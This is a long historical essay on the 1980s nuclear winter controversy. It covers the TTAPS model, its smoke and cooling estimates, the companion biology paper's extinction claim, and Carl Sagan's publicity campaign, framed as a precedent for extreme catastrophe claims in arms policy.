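# The nuclear winter controversy as a precedent for extreme catastrophe claims in arms policy

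## Nuclear arms and the discovery of the smoke problem, to 1982

Nuclear winter is the severe, prolonged cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could cause. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, named the idea and published its first temperature figures in *Science* in 1983. The group and its paper are both known as TTAPS, after the scientists' initials. Some of them argued that the superpowers therefore had to cut their arsenals by more than nine tenths. Other scientists then found milder cooling with better models, critics accused the group of political advocacy, and governments drew opposite conclusions from the same work. The episode bears on whether dire projections help the case for restraint or damage the credibility of the people who make them, a question that people who warn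 of catastrophe from artificial intelligence now face as well.

### Two arsenals and a quarrel about them

The number of nuclear weapons in the world peaked at about 70,000 in the 1980s, according to *Nuclear winter*, by the climate scientist Robock (2010). Nearly all of them belonged to the United States, which had somewhat more than 20,000 warheads in the early 1980s, and the Soviet Union, which had somewhat more than 30,000. These totals include both short-range battlefield weapons and strategic weapons that could reach the other side's homeland.

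The doctrine behind these numbers was deterrence. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes each side as trying to amass enough destructive power that the other would never strike first, for fear of a catastrophic counterattack. Deterrence therefore requires a force that can survive a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage. The doctrine does not specify how large that force must be, and much of the arms debate of the 1980s was fundamentally about its size.

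A nuclear planner can aim at the other side's weapons (missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports), which strategists call counterforce, or at its cities and industry, which they call countervalue. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment worked through examples of both in a 1979 report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, now online at Atomic Archive. Its simplest case is one megaton, the explosive energy of a million tonnes of TNT, over one city. Its attack on American silos uses two one-megaton weapons for each of 1,054 silos, more than 2,100 in total. Its attack on American military and economic targets together uses 3,325 weapons and 6,500 megatons. The line between the two kinds of attack is not clean, since the office expected even the silo attack to cause between 1 and 6 million later deaths from cancer if people had poor shelter from fallout. The distinction matters for the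 climate because a city holds far more to burn than the land around a silo.

Accurate missiles made counterforce attacks look feasible. This worried people on all sides, because a country that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to fire them early. Playboy's *The End of the World* (1978) illustrates this reasoning in an imagined opening scene, in which Soviet leaders in a bunker calculate that an American first strike might destroy 70 per cent of their retaliatory force. They therefore strike first, although they believe that nobody can win.

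Two political programmes grew out of this situation. The nuclear freeze movement, based on a call that the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote in 1980, wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. The proposal appealed to people partly because it was modest. It asked neither side to disarm first and would have left existing stockpiles in place. In June 1982 a crowd that some estimates put at a million people marched in New York for disarmament, and that August the House of Representatives came within two votes of endorsing a freeze.

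President Reagan, who took office in 1981, wanted to build up American nuclear forces first and negotiate reductions later, from a position of strength. His administration held that the Soviet Union had gained an advantage in accurate land-based missiles, and that a freeze would lock it in. It planned to build the MX heavy missile, a new bomber and a more accurate submarine missile, and it backed the stationing of new intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe. In March 1983 Reagan added the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. The government was therefore already opposing a moderate proposal, the freeze, when scientists raised the smoke problem.

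### From detonation to failed harvest

The physical argument is a chain, and each later dispute about nuclear winter concerns one or more of its links.

A nuclear detonation gives off a pulse of thermal radiation that can set materials alight kilometres away. The blast wave that follows breaks buildings open and starts more fires, though it can also blow flames out. A wildfire spreads from one point or a few, but a single nuclear detonation can ignite tens or hundreds of square kilometres at once, according to *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a report by SCOPE, an international scientific committee on the environment. Where there is plenty of fuel, little wind and flat ground, the separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with a strong central updraught that draws in wind from every side. A firestorm consumes nearly everything inside it.

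The most important component of smoke is soot, black particles that absorb light strongly. Researchers estimate the mass of soot by multiplying the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the fraction of that fuel that burns, and the mass of soot released per kilogram of fuel burned. They express the result in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. None of the four factors is well known for a modern city, and an error of a factor of two in each, all in the same direction, would make the total wrong by a factor of sixteen.

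How long the smoke stays in the air depends almost entirely on lofting, the rise of the smoke. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes particles out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has no rain, and its air mixes so slowly from top to bottom that particles can stay for years. A strong fire can drive smoke into the stratosphere directly, or sunlight can warm the dark particles, which then heat the air around them and rise with it. Researchers have long disputed how much smoke falls out on the way. At Hiroshima, an estimated 5 to 10 centimetres of black rain fell within one to three hours of the explosion. Birks and Stephens (1986), in *Possible Toxic Environments Following a Nuclear War*, report that researchers commonly assumed a prompt loss of about half the smoke "for the lack of any better evidence".

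Recent research on Hiroshima also provides some evidence on the height of the plume. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ядерная зима ближе, чем кажется*, a team under the atmospheric physicist David Romps started from the flight log of the *Enola Gay*, in which the navigator noted 97 minutes after the drop that the cloud was no longer visible. The team reconstructed the day's weather and ran 100,000 simulations of how far the crew could have seen. It concluded, with 95 per cent probability, that the plume had reached at least 11.3 kilometres, which is high in the troposphere. This supports the claim about height for one fire, but does not show how much soot stayed up.

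Winds then spread the smoke around the globe, within about a month in the troposphere and more slowly in the stratosphere. Optical depth is the usual measure of how much the smoke dims the sun. Each unit cuts direct light by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, so an optical depth of 1 lets through 37 per cent, and one of 4.6 lets through 1 per cent. In a simple calculation, Birks and Stephens spread 200 Tg of smoke evenly over the middle half of the Northern Hemisphere and find that it absorbs more than 99 per cent of the sunlight. If "half" means half the area, that is only about 1.6 grams of smoke above each square metre of ground. A layer this thin can block nearly all the sunlight, provided that the smoke is black and spreads evenly.

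The smoke would cool the ground as well as darken it, because soot blocks visible light but is fairly transparent to infrared radiation, the form in which the ground loses heat. The surface would therefore keep losing heat while receiving little, the reverse of the greenhouse effect. The interiors of continents would cool fastest. Coasts would cool less, and the oceans only slowly, because water stores so much heat. A war in summer would do the most damage, since there is more sunlight to lose and plants are not dormant. Farming would fail long before the land froze, because even a modest shortfall of warmth or light in the growing season is enough to make crops yield little.

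The National Academies committee stresses that uncertainty accumulates across these steps, so a forecast of famine is always less certain than a forecast of fire. A critic of nuclear winter can dispute any one of the steps, because the theory depends on all of them being at least roughly right.

### The ozone alarm

Scientists worried about ozone loss before anyone worked this chain through. In the early 1970s, the United States was arguing over supersonic airliners, and atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston first among them, had shown that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust might destroy ozone, the gas in the stratosphere that screens out ultraviolet light. Nuclear fireballs also make nitrogen oxides. In *Nuclear winter*, the social scientist Martin (1988) notes the irony that researchers first studied the effect of past bomb tests on ozone to show that the aircraft would do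 no great harm. Within a couple of years, others were asking what a full-scale war would do. According to a National Academies volume, one scientist was suggesting nearly complete loss of the ozone shield by 1974.

Nitric oxide destroys ozone in a repeating cycle. It takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes nitrogen dioxide, which then reacts with a free oxygen atom to form nitric oxide again. Each step also produces one molecule of ordinary oxygen. Birks and Stephens cite an estimate that one nitric oxide molecule can destroy 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a summary by US officials now online at Atomic Archive, estimates that each megaton produces up to 5,000 tons of nitric oxide, which comes to up to 50 million tons for a 10,000-megaton war.

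The National Academy of Sciences considered such a war in its 1975 study. The panel estimated that the Northern Hemisphere would lose 30 to 70 per cent of its ozone and the Southern 20 to 40 per cent. It was much less worried about the climate. It compared the dust from a nuclear war to that from a large volcanic eruption and concluded that the effects "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability" (quoted in AIP's *Wintry Doom*, 2022), though it would not rule out more dramatic ones. The panel had looked mainly at dust and had not fully accounted for smoke.

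Concern about ozone then eased because both superpowers were replacing the single very large warhead on each missile with several smaller ones, typically 100 to 500 kilotons apiece by the mid-1980s. The cloud from a smaller explosion does not rise as high, and nitrogen oxides do much less harm to ozone at lower altitudes. The Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded in 1979, according to its text on Atomic Archive, that serious depletion seemed likely only if the oxides reached 24 kilometres or more. That would take a thousand or more explosions of well over a megaton each, or bursts at high altitude. The office added that the chemistry was unsettled and that it could not rule depletion out.

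Figures from the Academy's next study, in 1985, show that the danger had shrunk a good deal but not disappeared, and that it depended heavily on warhead size. In a war fought with half of each side's strategic warheads, excluding any above 1.5 megatons, the nitrogen oxides rose no higher than 18 kilometres and the worst ozone loss in the Northern Hemisphere was 17 per cent. Adding a hundred Soviet warheads of 20 megatons raised the loss to 43 per cent.

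Jonathan Schell, a journalist at *The New Yorker*, argued in a series of articles that nuclear war could end the human species, chiefly through the loss of ozone. The articles became the book *The Fate of the Earth*. (Martin dates them to 1981; they ran in February 1982.) Schell claimed only that extinction was possible, but he held that the possibility put people under the same obligation as certainty would, since nobody has the right to gamble with the whole species. The peace movement took the work up widely. By then, in Martin's judgement, the basis for massive ozone destruction "had largely evaporated". Schell's moral argument could survive that, because it needed only a possibility. His physical mechanism was less secure, and the readers he persuaded had no easy way of knowing that.

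### Twilight at noon

The editors of *Ambio*, an environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, were meanwhile planning a special issue for 1982 on the effects of nuclear war. They asked Crutzen, a Dutch chemist then working in Germany, to cover the atmosphere, and he wrote the article with John Birks of the University of Colorado. Both knew the ozone problem well, and they began with it. They ran their model on the war that *Ambio* had specified and found no significant loss of stratospheric ozone, because the warheads were too small.

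Crutzen and Birks began considering smoke because of a question about smog. The large fires of a nuclear war would release the same gases that form ozone and other irritants over a polluted city, and the two men thought a war might produce such smog across much of the hemisphere. But smog needs sunlight to form. Birks and Stephens recall that the pair first estimated the amount of smoke because they worried it might block the sunlight and spoil the smog calculation. Crutzen was unusually well placed to make the estimate. He had recently sampled smoke from burning forests in Brazil and, according to AIP, had also noticed on rereading the 1975 study that the panel had paid little attention to fires.

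*O que é inverno nuclear?*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante that draws on a history Birks published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2026, reports that about a million square kilometres of forest would burn and release 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. Spread over the Northern Hemisphere, this smoke would remove between 50 and 99 per cent of the sunlight at noon. A passage from the paper, reproduced on AZ Quotes, gives the same range as a reduction by a factor of at least two and possibly more than a hundred. The paper's term for the result was "twilight at noon".

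In optical depth, that range runs from about 0.7 to 4.6, nearly sevenfold, while the estimate of smoke varies only by a factor of two. Most of the uncertainty must therefore have come from other factors, such as how much light each gram of smoke absorbs and how long the smoke stays up. The effects range from something like a heavily overcast day at the lower end to light too dim for plants to grow at the upper end.

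Crutzen and Birks did not calculate a temperature, as Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) make explicit in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*. Later writers tend to attribute the prediction of cold to their paper anyway. The AIP history, for example, says Crutzen concluded that war could bring a "frozen twilight". He and Birks predicted the twilight, but the prediction of freezing came a year later, with TTAPS. Crutzen and Birks also based their headline figure on forest fires, although they expected cities and oil and gas fields to burn too. The later argument relied mainly on smoke from cities, which is sootier.

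Nobody had done the smoke calculation before, although the facts behind it were not new. Some studies in the 1960s had mentioned in passing that smoke from a nuclear war might affect the climate, and foresters had long known that a large fire could dim the sun thousands of miles downwind. Martin suggests that military researchers cared mostly about the immediate effects, which matter for fighting and deterrence, and that the revival of the peace movement made scientists and editors readier to look further. He is surely right that politics helped bring about the commission, but it is harder to see politics in the finding. Crutzen and Birks started from ozone, reported that the danger there was smaller than people feared, and came upon the smoke while checking something else. Later critics would have a better case against the way other scientists presented nuclear winter than against this discovery.

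### What an extreme claim does to its neighbours

By the end of 1982 the freeze movement had a moderate demand and a large following. It had also absorbed one claim of possible extinction whose physical basis had weakened, and a second, better-founded claim of catastrophe would soon follow. Extreme claims like these may help or harm moderate positions on the same side, which sociologists call the radical flank effect.

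Extreme demands could help moderate ones by making them look cautious in comparison. If some people demand that the superpowers scrap nine warheads in ten, officials who would never agree to that may accept a halt at present levels to relieve the pressure. Extreme claims could also hurt moderates. If the people making them turn out to be wrong, or merely look partisan, opponents can treat everyone on the same side as unreliable, including those who never made the extreme claims.

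Scientists with a better climate model can publicly refute a forecast of July temperatures, but they cannot refute a demand for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals that way. An extreme forecast may therefore help moderate advocates of arms reduction at first and harm them later, once other scientists have checked it. Separating the two effects requires looking at what moderates gained while the forecast stood, and at whether opponents used any revision against the forecasters alone or against arms reduction as a whole.

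## The 1983 TTAPS study and how it reached its result

Crutzen and Birks had estimated how dark the world might become, but not how much it would cool. To estimate the cooling, the TTAPS group had to work out how a thick layer of smoke changes the flow of heat between the sun, the air and the ground. Three of them had already spent years on a similar problem. In 1971 the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a planet-wide dust storm, and Sagan and his colleagues saw that the dust had warmed the Martian air and cooled the surface. Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, that Pollack and Toon of NASA's Ames Research Center were eager to apply this to the Earth. The group calculated how far temperatures should drop after a large volcanic eruption, generally a fraction of a degree, and the results agreed well with measurements. Turco, who had studied nuclear weapons for many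 years, then joined them. They began with the dust that nuclear explosions throw up, and added smoke when they heard about Crutzen and Birks's work.

The group could test its equations against the eruptions, a check that most forecasts about nuclear war lack. But volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, and they had changed the temperature by less than a degree. The group was now applying the same methods to black smoke and temperature changes of tens of degrees.

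### The imaginary wars

For each war it considered, the group chose a total explosive yield, the number and size of the weapons, the share that would burst at ground level, and the share that would fall on cities or industry. Five of the cases show how widely these choices varied.

| Case | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline exchange | 5,000 | about 10,400 | 20% |
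| Largest exchange with existing arsenals | 10,000 | about 16,000 | 15% |
| Attack on weapons only | 3,000 | more than 2,000 | none |
| Smaller exchange | 1,000 | more than 2,000 | 25% |
| Attack on city centres | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |

In the baseline war, somewhat more than half of the yield exploded at ground level, mainly against missile silos and other hardened targets. These explosions throw up hundreds of millions of tonnes of dust, much of it directly into the stratosphere. Explosions in the air start fires instead. TTAPS put the smoke from the baseline war at 225 Tg, more than half of it from cities and about a third from forests and grassland. DeHaas cites this figure and adds that only 5 per cent of the smoke went into the stratosphere, and that estimates of the smoke from a nuclear war "span a wide range".

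That 5 per cent comes to about 11 Tg. The other 214 Tg began in the troposphere, so the length of the cold depended heavily on how quickly rain removed it. TTAPS allowed for rain but could not calculate how the smoke itself would change the rainfall, because their model did not simulate weather.

### A single column of air

The group linked three computer models. The first estimated how much dust and smoke each war would put at different heights. The second tracked the particles as they stuck together, sank, mixed vertically and washed out. The third calculated how much sunlight and infrared radiation each layer of air absorbed and emitted, and simulated warm air rising wherever a layer became unstable. From this it derived the temperature at each height over the following weeks.

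The model had only one dimension, height, and in effect treated the whole Northern Hemisphere as a single column of air. It had no winds to bring mild air in from the sea and no gaps in the smoke. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues described two further simplifications. The model used the year's average sunlight, so it had no seasons, and it treated land and ocean separately, so the land could not draw on heat stored in the ocean. They wrote that they had offered the results as first-order estimates, which give the rough size of an effect.

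A simple calculation shows why a column like this gets so cold. It assumes an Earth that reflects no sunlight, under a single layer of air that lets sunlight through but absorbs all infrared radiation. The ground receives heat from the sun and an equal amount from the warm layer above it, and it settles at 331 kelvin, or 58 °C. If black smoke fills the layer, the layer absorbs all the sunlight, and the ground receives only the heat that the layer sends down, which is half of what it received before. The heat that a surface gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the heat divides the temperature by the fourth root of 2, about 1.19, and the ground cools to 278 kelvin, or 5 °C. Both temperatures are too high for the real Earth, which reflects about 30 per cent of its sunlight. The drop of 53 degrees equals the warming that the greenhouse effect had provided, which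 is lost because sunlight no longer reaches the ground, where the air could trap its heat.

### The result and its printed caveats

In the baseline case, the land cooled from about 13 °C to about minus 23 °C within a month and stayed below freezing for months. For many of the wars of several thousand megatons, TTAPS reported average light at a few per cent of normal and land temperatures between minus 15 and minus 25 °C. Even the mildest cases, which included the attack on weapons only and the 1,000-megaton exchange, cooled the land by 5 to 10 °C, which would ruin a growing season.

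The group called these results "necessarily imprecise" in the paper's opening lines but held that the most probable effects were serious. At the end, they explained that they had used a one-dimensional model and incomplete data, and that nobody could test the results by experiment. They also said they could not forecast how the winds would change, or whether the new winds would keep the smoke up or disperse it. They asked other scientists to examine the work critically.

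Their most important caveat was that the model's temperatures applied to land unaffected by the sea. TTAPS estimated that heat from the oceans would make the real cooling about 10 per cent smaller in continental interiors and about 70 per cent smaller along coasts. This would reduce the baseline drop of roughly 36 °C to about 32 °C inland and 11 °C on the coast, so a coast that started at 13 °C would stay just above freezing on average. MacCracken, a climate modeller at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, likewise projected cooling of perhaps a few tens of degrees in mid-continent and much less near the sea.

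So the 1983 paper already contained a milder forecast for the places where a large part of humanity lives. Martin observes that most readers and commentators concentrated on the tables and the abstract, which featured the extreme results for land, and missed the qualification in the text. In 1990 Turco and colleagues summarized the 1983 projection as an average land cooling of 10 to 25 °C, with a maximum of 30 to 35 °C in continental interiors. That is a fair account of the whole paper, but in 1983 the figure of minus 23 °C stood out. Readers could easily mistake it for the temperature of all land, when it described the middle of a continent under an unbroken layer of smoke.

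### Why the smoke estimate decides the outcome

Optical depth links tonnes of smoke to degrees of cooling. The following example uses round numbers and does not reproduce any run of the TTAPS model. It assumes that a given mass of soot is spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, which has an area of 2.55 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, and that each gram absorbs as much light as a black screen of 5 square metres. The optical depth is then the number of grams above each square metre of ground, multiplied by 5, and it determines the share of direct light that gets through.

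| Soot (Tg) | Grams per square metre | Optical depth | Light getting through, sun overhead | Light getting through, sun 30° above the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.59 | 2.9 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 38% | 14% |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 75% | 56% |

The last column is lower because light from a low sun takes a slanting path through the smoke, twice as long at that angle.

With 150 Tg of soot, noon is too dark for most plants to grow. With 15 Tg, it is like a hazy day, though losing a quarter of the sunlight over a whole hemisphere is still a serious shock to the climate. This tenfold difference in soot is smaller than the sixteenfold error that could build up across the four quantities behind any soot estimate. Researchers who agree about the physics of the atmosphere could therefore reach either result because they honestly disagree about fires.

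The exponential also means that an error in the amount of smoke matters less when there is already a lot of it. Doubling 150 Tg to 300 Tg cuts the light from 5 per cent to 0.3 per cent, which makes little practical difference because the ground has already lost nearly all its sunlight. Halving 50 Tg to 25 Tg makes a large difference, raising the light from 38 to 61 per cent. The baseline's 225 Tg gives an optical depth of 4.4 by this calculation, well into the range where more smoke hardly matters. This helps to explain why TTAPS found rather similar temperatures for several very different large wars. The curve has no sudden drop, but the light does fade quickly over a certain range of smoke, so it was natural for TTAPS to suggest that severe effects set in above a fairly sharp threshold.

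The TTAPS model also assumed that the smoke spread evenly, which produces the greatest average darkness from each tonne. An even layer of 50 Tg lets 38 per cent of sunlight through across the hemisphere. If the same smoke covered only half the hemisphere, that half would get 14 per cent of its light and the other half would get all of it, for an average of 57 per cent. Smoke would be patchy in the first weeks after a real war, so this assumption biased the model towards cold.

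### The 100-megaton case

TTAPS wrote in the abstract that the yield needed for major climatic effects "may be very low". They added that about 100 megatons over major urban centres could produce an average optical depth above 2 for weeks and freezing temperatures on land for months, even in summer. The model did not simulate summer, so the claim about summer was an inference from a run with average sunlight.

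The study's 100-megaton case used about 1 per cent of the explosive power that a full-scale war of the time might have used, and many people concluded that any small nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. But as Martin explains, the case involved 1,000 bombs of 100 kilotons each and the burning of a vast number of cities, each of just the right size, though readers often took it to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities. Each bomb had nearly seven times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and only the two superpowers owned as many as 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1983.

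At the same 5 square metres per gram as before, the 100-megaton city attack would have to produce about 100 Tg of soot, or one teragram per megaton, to reach an optical depth of 2 over the hemisphere. The baseline war produced 225 Tg from 5,000 megatons, less than a twentieth as much per megaton. The city attack could produce so much more per megaton because none of its weapons were used on missile silos and each burned a crowded city centre, which held far more fuel per square metre than a suburb or a forest.

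The paper's other cases show how much depended on these choices. In the 1,000-megaton exchange, which had ten times the yield of the city attack, a quarter of the yield hit cities and industry, and the land cooled by only 5 to 10 °C. The Office of Technology Assessment had assumed in 1979 that an attacker would use two one-megaton weapons per silo. At that rate, a 100-megaton attack on silos would cover 50 of them and might burn no city. Martin thinks any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably produce little cooling.

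He also points out that TTAPS had designed scenarios with very different yields but fairly similar amounts of smoke. A set that ranged more widely in smoke would have made the results look more sensitive to targeting. Later in the decade, people argued bitterly over whether the group had chosen its cases for effect. Either way, the 100-megaton case correctly showed that megatons are a poor guide to the effect on the climate, because the cooling depends on what burns. A small arsenal aimed at cities could therefore do more harm to the climate than a larger one aimed at silos, but people came to read the case, wrongly, as showing that every small war would do so. Stafforini's online bibliography, for example, summarises the paper as finding that "just 100 megatons" could have severe effects on the climate, without mentioning in that sentence that the targets were cities.

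### The biologists' paper and the word extinction

Directly after TTAPS, *Science* printed a companion paper, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich, Harte, Harwell and colleagues, 1983). The ecologist Paul Ehrlich, well known for *The Population Bomb*, led its twenty authors, and Sagan, who also co-wrote TTAPS, was among them. The paper took the cold and darkness as given and examined how they would affect living things.

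Ehrlich and colleagues used a "severe" version of the 10,000-megaton war instead of the baseline, with less favourable assumptions about the smoke and dust. They explained that decision-makers ought to know what the wars most likely to cause lasting effects could do. There is a case for this, since an engineer designing a dam considers the worst flood as well as the usual one. But readers who met the two papers together could easily mistake the biological consequences for those of the baseline war, which was half the size and had milder assumptions. According to Martin, Ehrlich and colleagues also applied the TTAPS results for land to the whole globe, without allowing for the moderating effect of the oceans.

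The argument starts with plants and moves up the food chain. With only a few per cent of normal light, most plants use more energy than they can capture. Cold damages them further, especially in spring and summer, because plants harden against frost gradually in autumn and have no protection against a freeze in July. Tropical plants are even more vulnerable because most never develop this protection. Rice can fail to set grain after a short spell of merely cool weather. Animals that survive the cold have little to eat, and their drinking water is frozen. In the sea, darkness kills the microscopic algae that feed almost everything else. When the smoke clears, more ultraviolet light comes through a damaged ozone layer.

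The central problem for people is food. Farming in rich countries needs fuel, fertiliser, seed and transport, all of which a war would disrupt, and many poor countries import grain from the countries that would be fighting. The authors expected output from farms and wild ecosystems to be severely limited for a year or more, and survivors to face starvation, cold, darkness and high doses of radiation. Countries untouched by the war would also suffer because they depend on world trade.

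This part of the argument is strong because it requires only moderate cooling. One failed harvest across the Northern Hemisphere could kill more people than the bombs. Martin objects that the paper lists the dangers but omits what might reduce them. Rich countries could make their grain stocks last much longer by eating less and by eating grain instead of feeding it to animals. Poor countries could grow food on land that now produces crops for export. The paper also raised the loss of ozone without noting how much that danger had shrunk. These objections lower the expected toll but don't eliminate it. Grain stocks would help for a while, but in the war that Ehrlich and colleagues considered, people would have had to survive at least a year with almost no harvest and with their transport in ruins.

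The paper then stated that the human population "conceivably could be reduced to prehistoric levels or below", and that extinction of the species "cannot be excluded". It gave very little argument for the second claim. According to Martin, human extinction appears only in the summary and conclusion, not in the body of the paper. The paper lists hazards without explaining precisely how, together, they could kill everyone.

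That last step, from killing nearly everyone to killing everyone, is hard to justify because the argument has to cover even the best-placed survivors. Martin's counterexample is Tasmania, a Southern Hemisphere island with plenty of hydroelectric power for heating, a modest population and a great many sheep, which could feed people through a lost harvest. A case for extinction would have to explain why people in such places would die too, perhaps over generations, and Ehrlich and colleagues did not explain this.

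They could reply, correctly, that they had claimed only that extinction "cannot be excluded". That phrase is compatible with a probability of one in three or one in a million. To exclude extinction, somebody would have had to show that the likely survivors would last, and nobody had studied this. The sentence therefore reported only an open question, but it came at the end of a summary in which every earlier sentence described a consequence that the authors had argued for. A reader could reasonably suppose that it had the same support.

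The paper's conclusion also attached a condition, and *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter*, an editorial on the two papers in a conservation journal, repeats it. If cold and darkness envelop the whole planet and most of the world's species die out, "in that event" the extinction of *Homo sapiens* cannot be excluded either. The summary sentence does not state this condition explicitly.

TTAPS had been more restrained. They ended their abstract with the judgement that cold, dark and radioactivity together ["could pose a serious threat to human survivors and to other species"]. People soon confused the two statements, and Atomic Archive attributes the one about extinction to TTAPS. Critics could later hold the group responsible for a claim that four of its five members had not signed.

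### Review before publication

TTAPS circulated a draft in the spring of 1983, and that April about a hundred scientists met privately in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to review it. Physicists and atmospheric scientists examined the calculations first, and biologists then considered what the results would mean for life. The companion paper grew out of the biologists' discussions, and its abstract in the US Department of Energy's database describes its conclusions as the consensus of the meeting on the biological consequences.

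The review led to changes in the paper on physical effects. Martin reports MacCracken's account that the draft used a baseline war of 10,000 megatons and that its smoke density was off by a factor of two. After receiving comments, TTAPS corrected the error and reduced the baseline to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, leaving the consequences of the baseline war unchanged. The biologists had used what they considered the largest plausible war, which matched the 10,000-megaton case after the correction. On this account, the correction explains part of the gap between the two papers.

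The 5,000-megaton baseline was the more defensible one, because it was close to the roughly 5,700 megatons that *Ambio* had assumed for its special issue. The correction by a factor of two also shows that somebody had checked the numbers closely, though a suspicious reader may find it convenient that the headline result survived it. Russell Seitz, a critic of the theory, later claimed that the work had sidestepped peer review, which TTAPS denied. The meeting was a review by invitation, organised by people who wanted to present the findings to the public, and it was no substitute for independent calculations with a better model. It still gave the work more scrutiny than most papers receive before they reach a journal. The meeting's weakest result was the consensus on extinction, because the biologists' agreement that they could not rule it out added no evidence that it might happen.

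The paper's title also changed before publication. Sagan (1983) cited it as "Global Atmospheric Consequences of Nuclear War" in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that appeared while the paper was in press. When *Science* published it on 23 December 1983, the title began with "Nuclear Winter". Reason (1985) pointed out in *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* that Sagan's article in *Parade* and a large public conference had announced the results nearly two months before other scientists could read the paper in a journal.

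## The public launch and the argument for deep cuts, 1983 to 1984

Carl Sagan became the public face of nuclear winter. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports the view of David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, that Sagan knew the work intimately but was not a major scientific contributor to it. The group needed him for his influence and his fame as the presenter of *Cosmos*, a hugely popular television series. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director was afraid of provoking the Reagan administration, and Sagan got the director to drop his objections.

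### Eight weeks of publicity

The organisers of the launch hired a public relations firm, Porter & Novelli, in April 1983, the month the invited reviewers met in Cambridge, so they had begun preparing the announcement before TTAPS finished revising the paper. Reason, a magazine hostile to the whole enterprise, cites the firm's chairman as its source for a final cost of $100,000 and for efforts to place the story in *Parade* and on Phil Donahue's television talk show. Martin says only that the cost was at least many tens of thousands of dollars. None of this shows that anyone changed a number to suit the campaign, and the reviewers did get TTAPS to correct the draft.

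Sagan's article appeared in *Parade* on Sunday 30 October. The cover showed the Earth half in grey shadow, with the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. Smithsonian magazine says that more than 10 million Americans received *Parade*, while Martin gives its circulation as 30 million. Sagan wrote that in the 5,000-megaton baseline war, land temperatures would fall to minus 25 °C and stay below freezing for months, even if the war came in summer. He also warned of more fallout than earlier studies had found. About half the land in the northern mid-latitudes could receive more than 100 rads, and roughly 30 per cent could receive more than 250. A dose of 400 rads is more likely than not to kill.

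Some of what Sagan wrote in *Parade* went further than the papers then in press. Where the biologists wrote that the human population "conceivably could" fall to prehistoric levels, Sagan wrote that it "would", and he called extinction, which they could not exclude, "a real possibility". He also told readers that the group had worked out how the particles would spread in longitude and latitude. The group's model could not do that because its only dimension was height, as he acknowledged in *Foreign Affairs* a few weeks later. The typical yield he gave also fell, from 2 megatons for a strategic warhead in *Parade* to about half a megaton for a thermonuclear weapon in *Foreign Affairs*.

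He conceded in *Parade* that the effects might be more modest than the group had calculated. But he asked which assumption was really conservative when billions of lives were at stake, and he argued that experts on nuclear weapons had usually erred by underestimating their effects. In the Bravo test of 1954, a bomb exploded with about twice its expected yield, the wind shifted, and fallout came down on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, more than 200 kilometres away. That record is a good reason to expect effects that nobody has thought of, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a known effect will turn out larger or smaller than a crude model predicts.

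The conference opened in Washington the next day. Some 600 scientists and environmentalists attended, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. *The long term biological consequences of nuclear war*, a contemporary account, calls it a "media conference" meant to present the findings to journalists, congressional leaders and federal officials. Sagan presented the physics and Ehrlich the biology. The climax was a 90-minute television link with Moscow, on which four Soviet scientists said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. One of them was Evgeni Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In a recording used in a Retro Report documentary, Sagan told the audience that a nuclear war might be "absolutely devastating for nations far removed from the conflict".

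Time gave its readers a simpler and grimmer version. It reported that Sagan and Ehrlich had both taken the 5,000-megaton war as their baseline, but the consequences the biologists described were for a war twice that size. It also said that most of the ozone layer would burn off, though even the worst case in the National Academy's next study was a 43 per cent loss. The magazine did quote Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, calling the projections "premature", and noted that his associates at Livermore thought they might be two or three times too severe.

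The formal programme kept to science. The proceedings, which Ehrlich and others published as *The Cold and the Dark*, consist of the two lectures, a panel on the atmosphere, a panel on biology and the dialogue with Moscow, with no separate session on policy. Keeping science and policy separate allows someone who opposes deep cuts to accept the physics, but this was hard to do before an audience of officials, reporters and campaigners. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader attended and wrote a column titled *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'*, with the subtitle "Suicide of the Species". He noticed that many people got the message on the first day and did not return for the second, when the panels went into the detail. The public heard both the science and the policy from Sagan in the same week, because Time's report already included his conclusion that the superpowers should cut their 17,000 warheads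 to fewer than 1,000.

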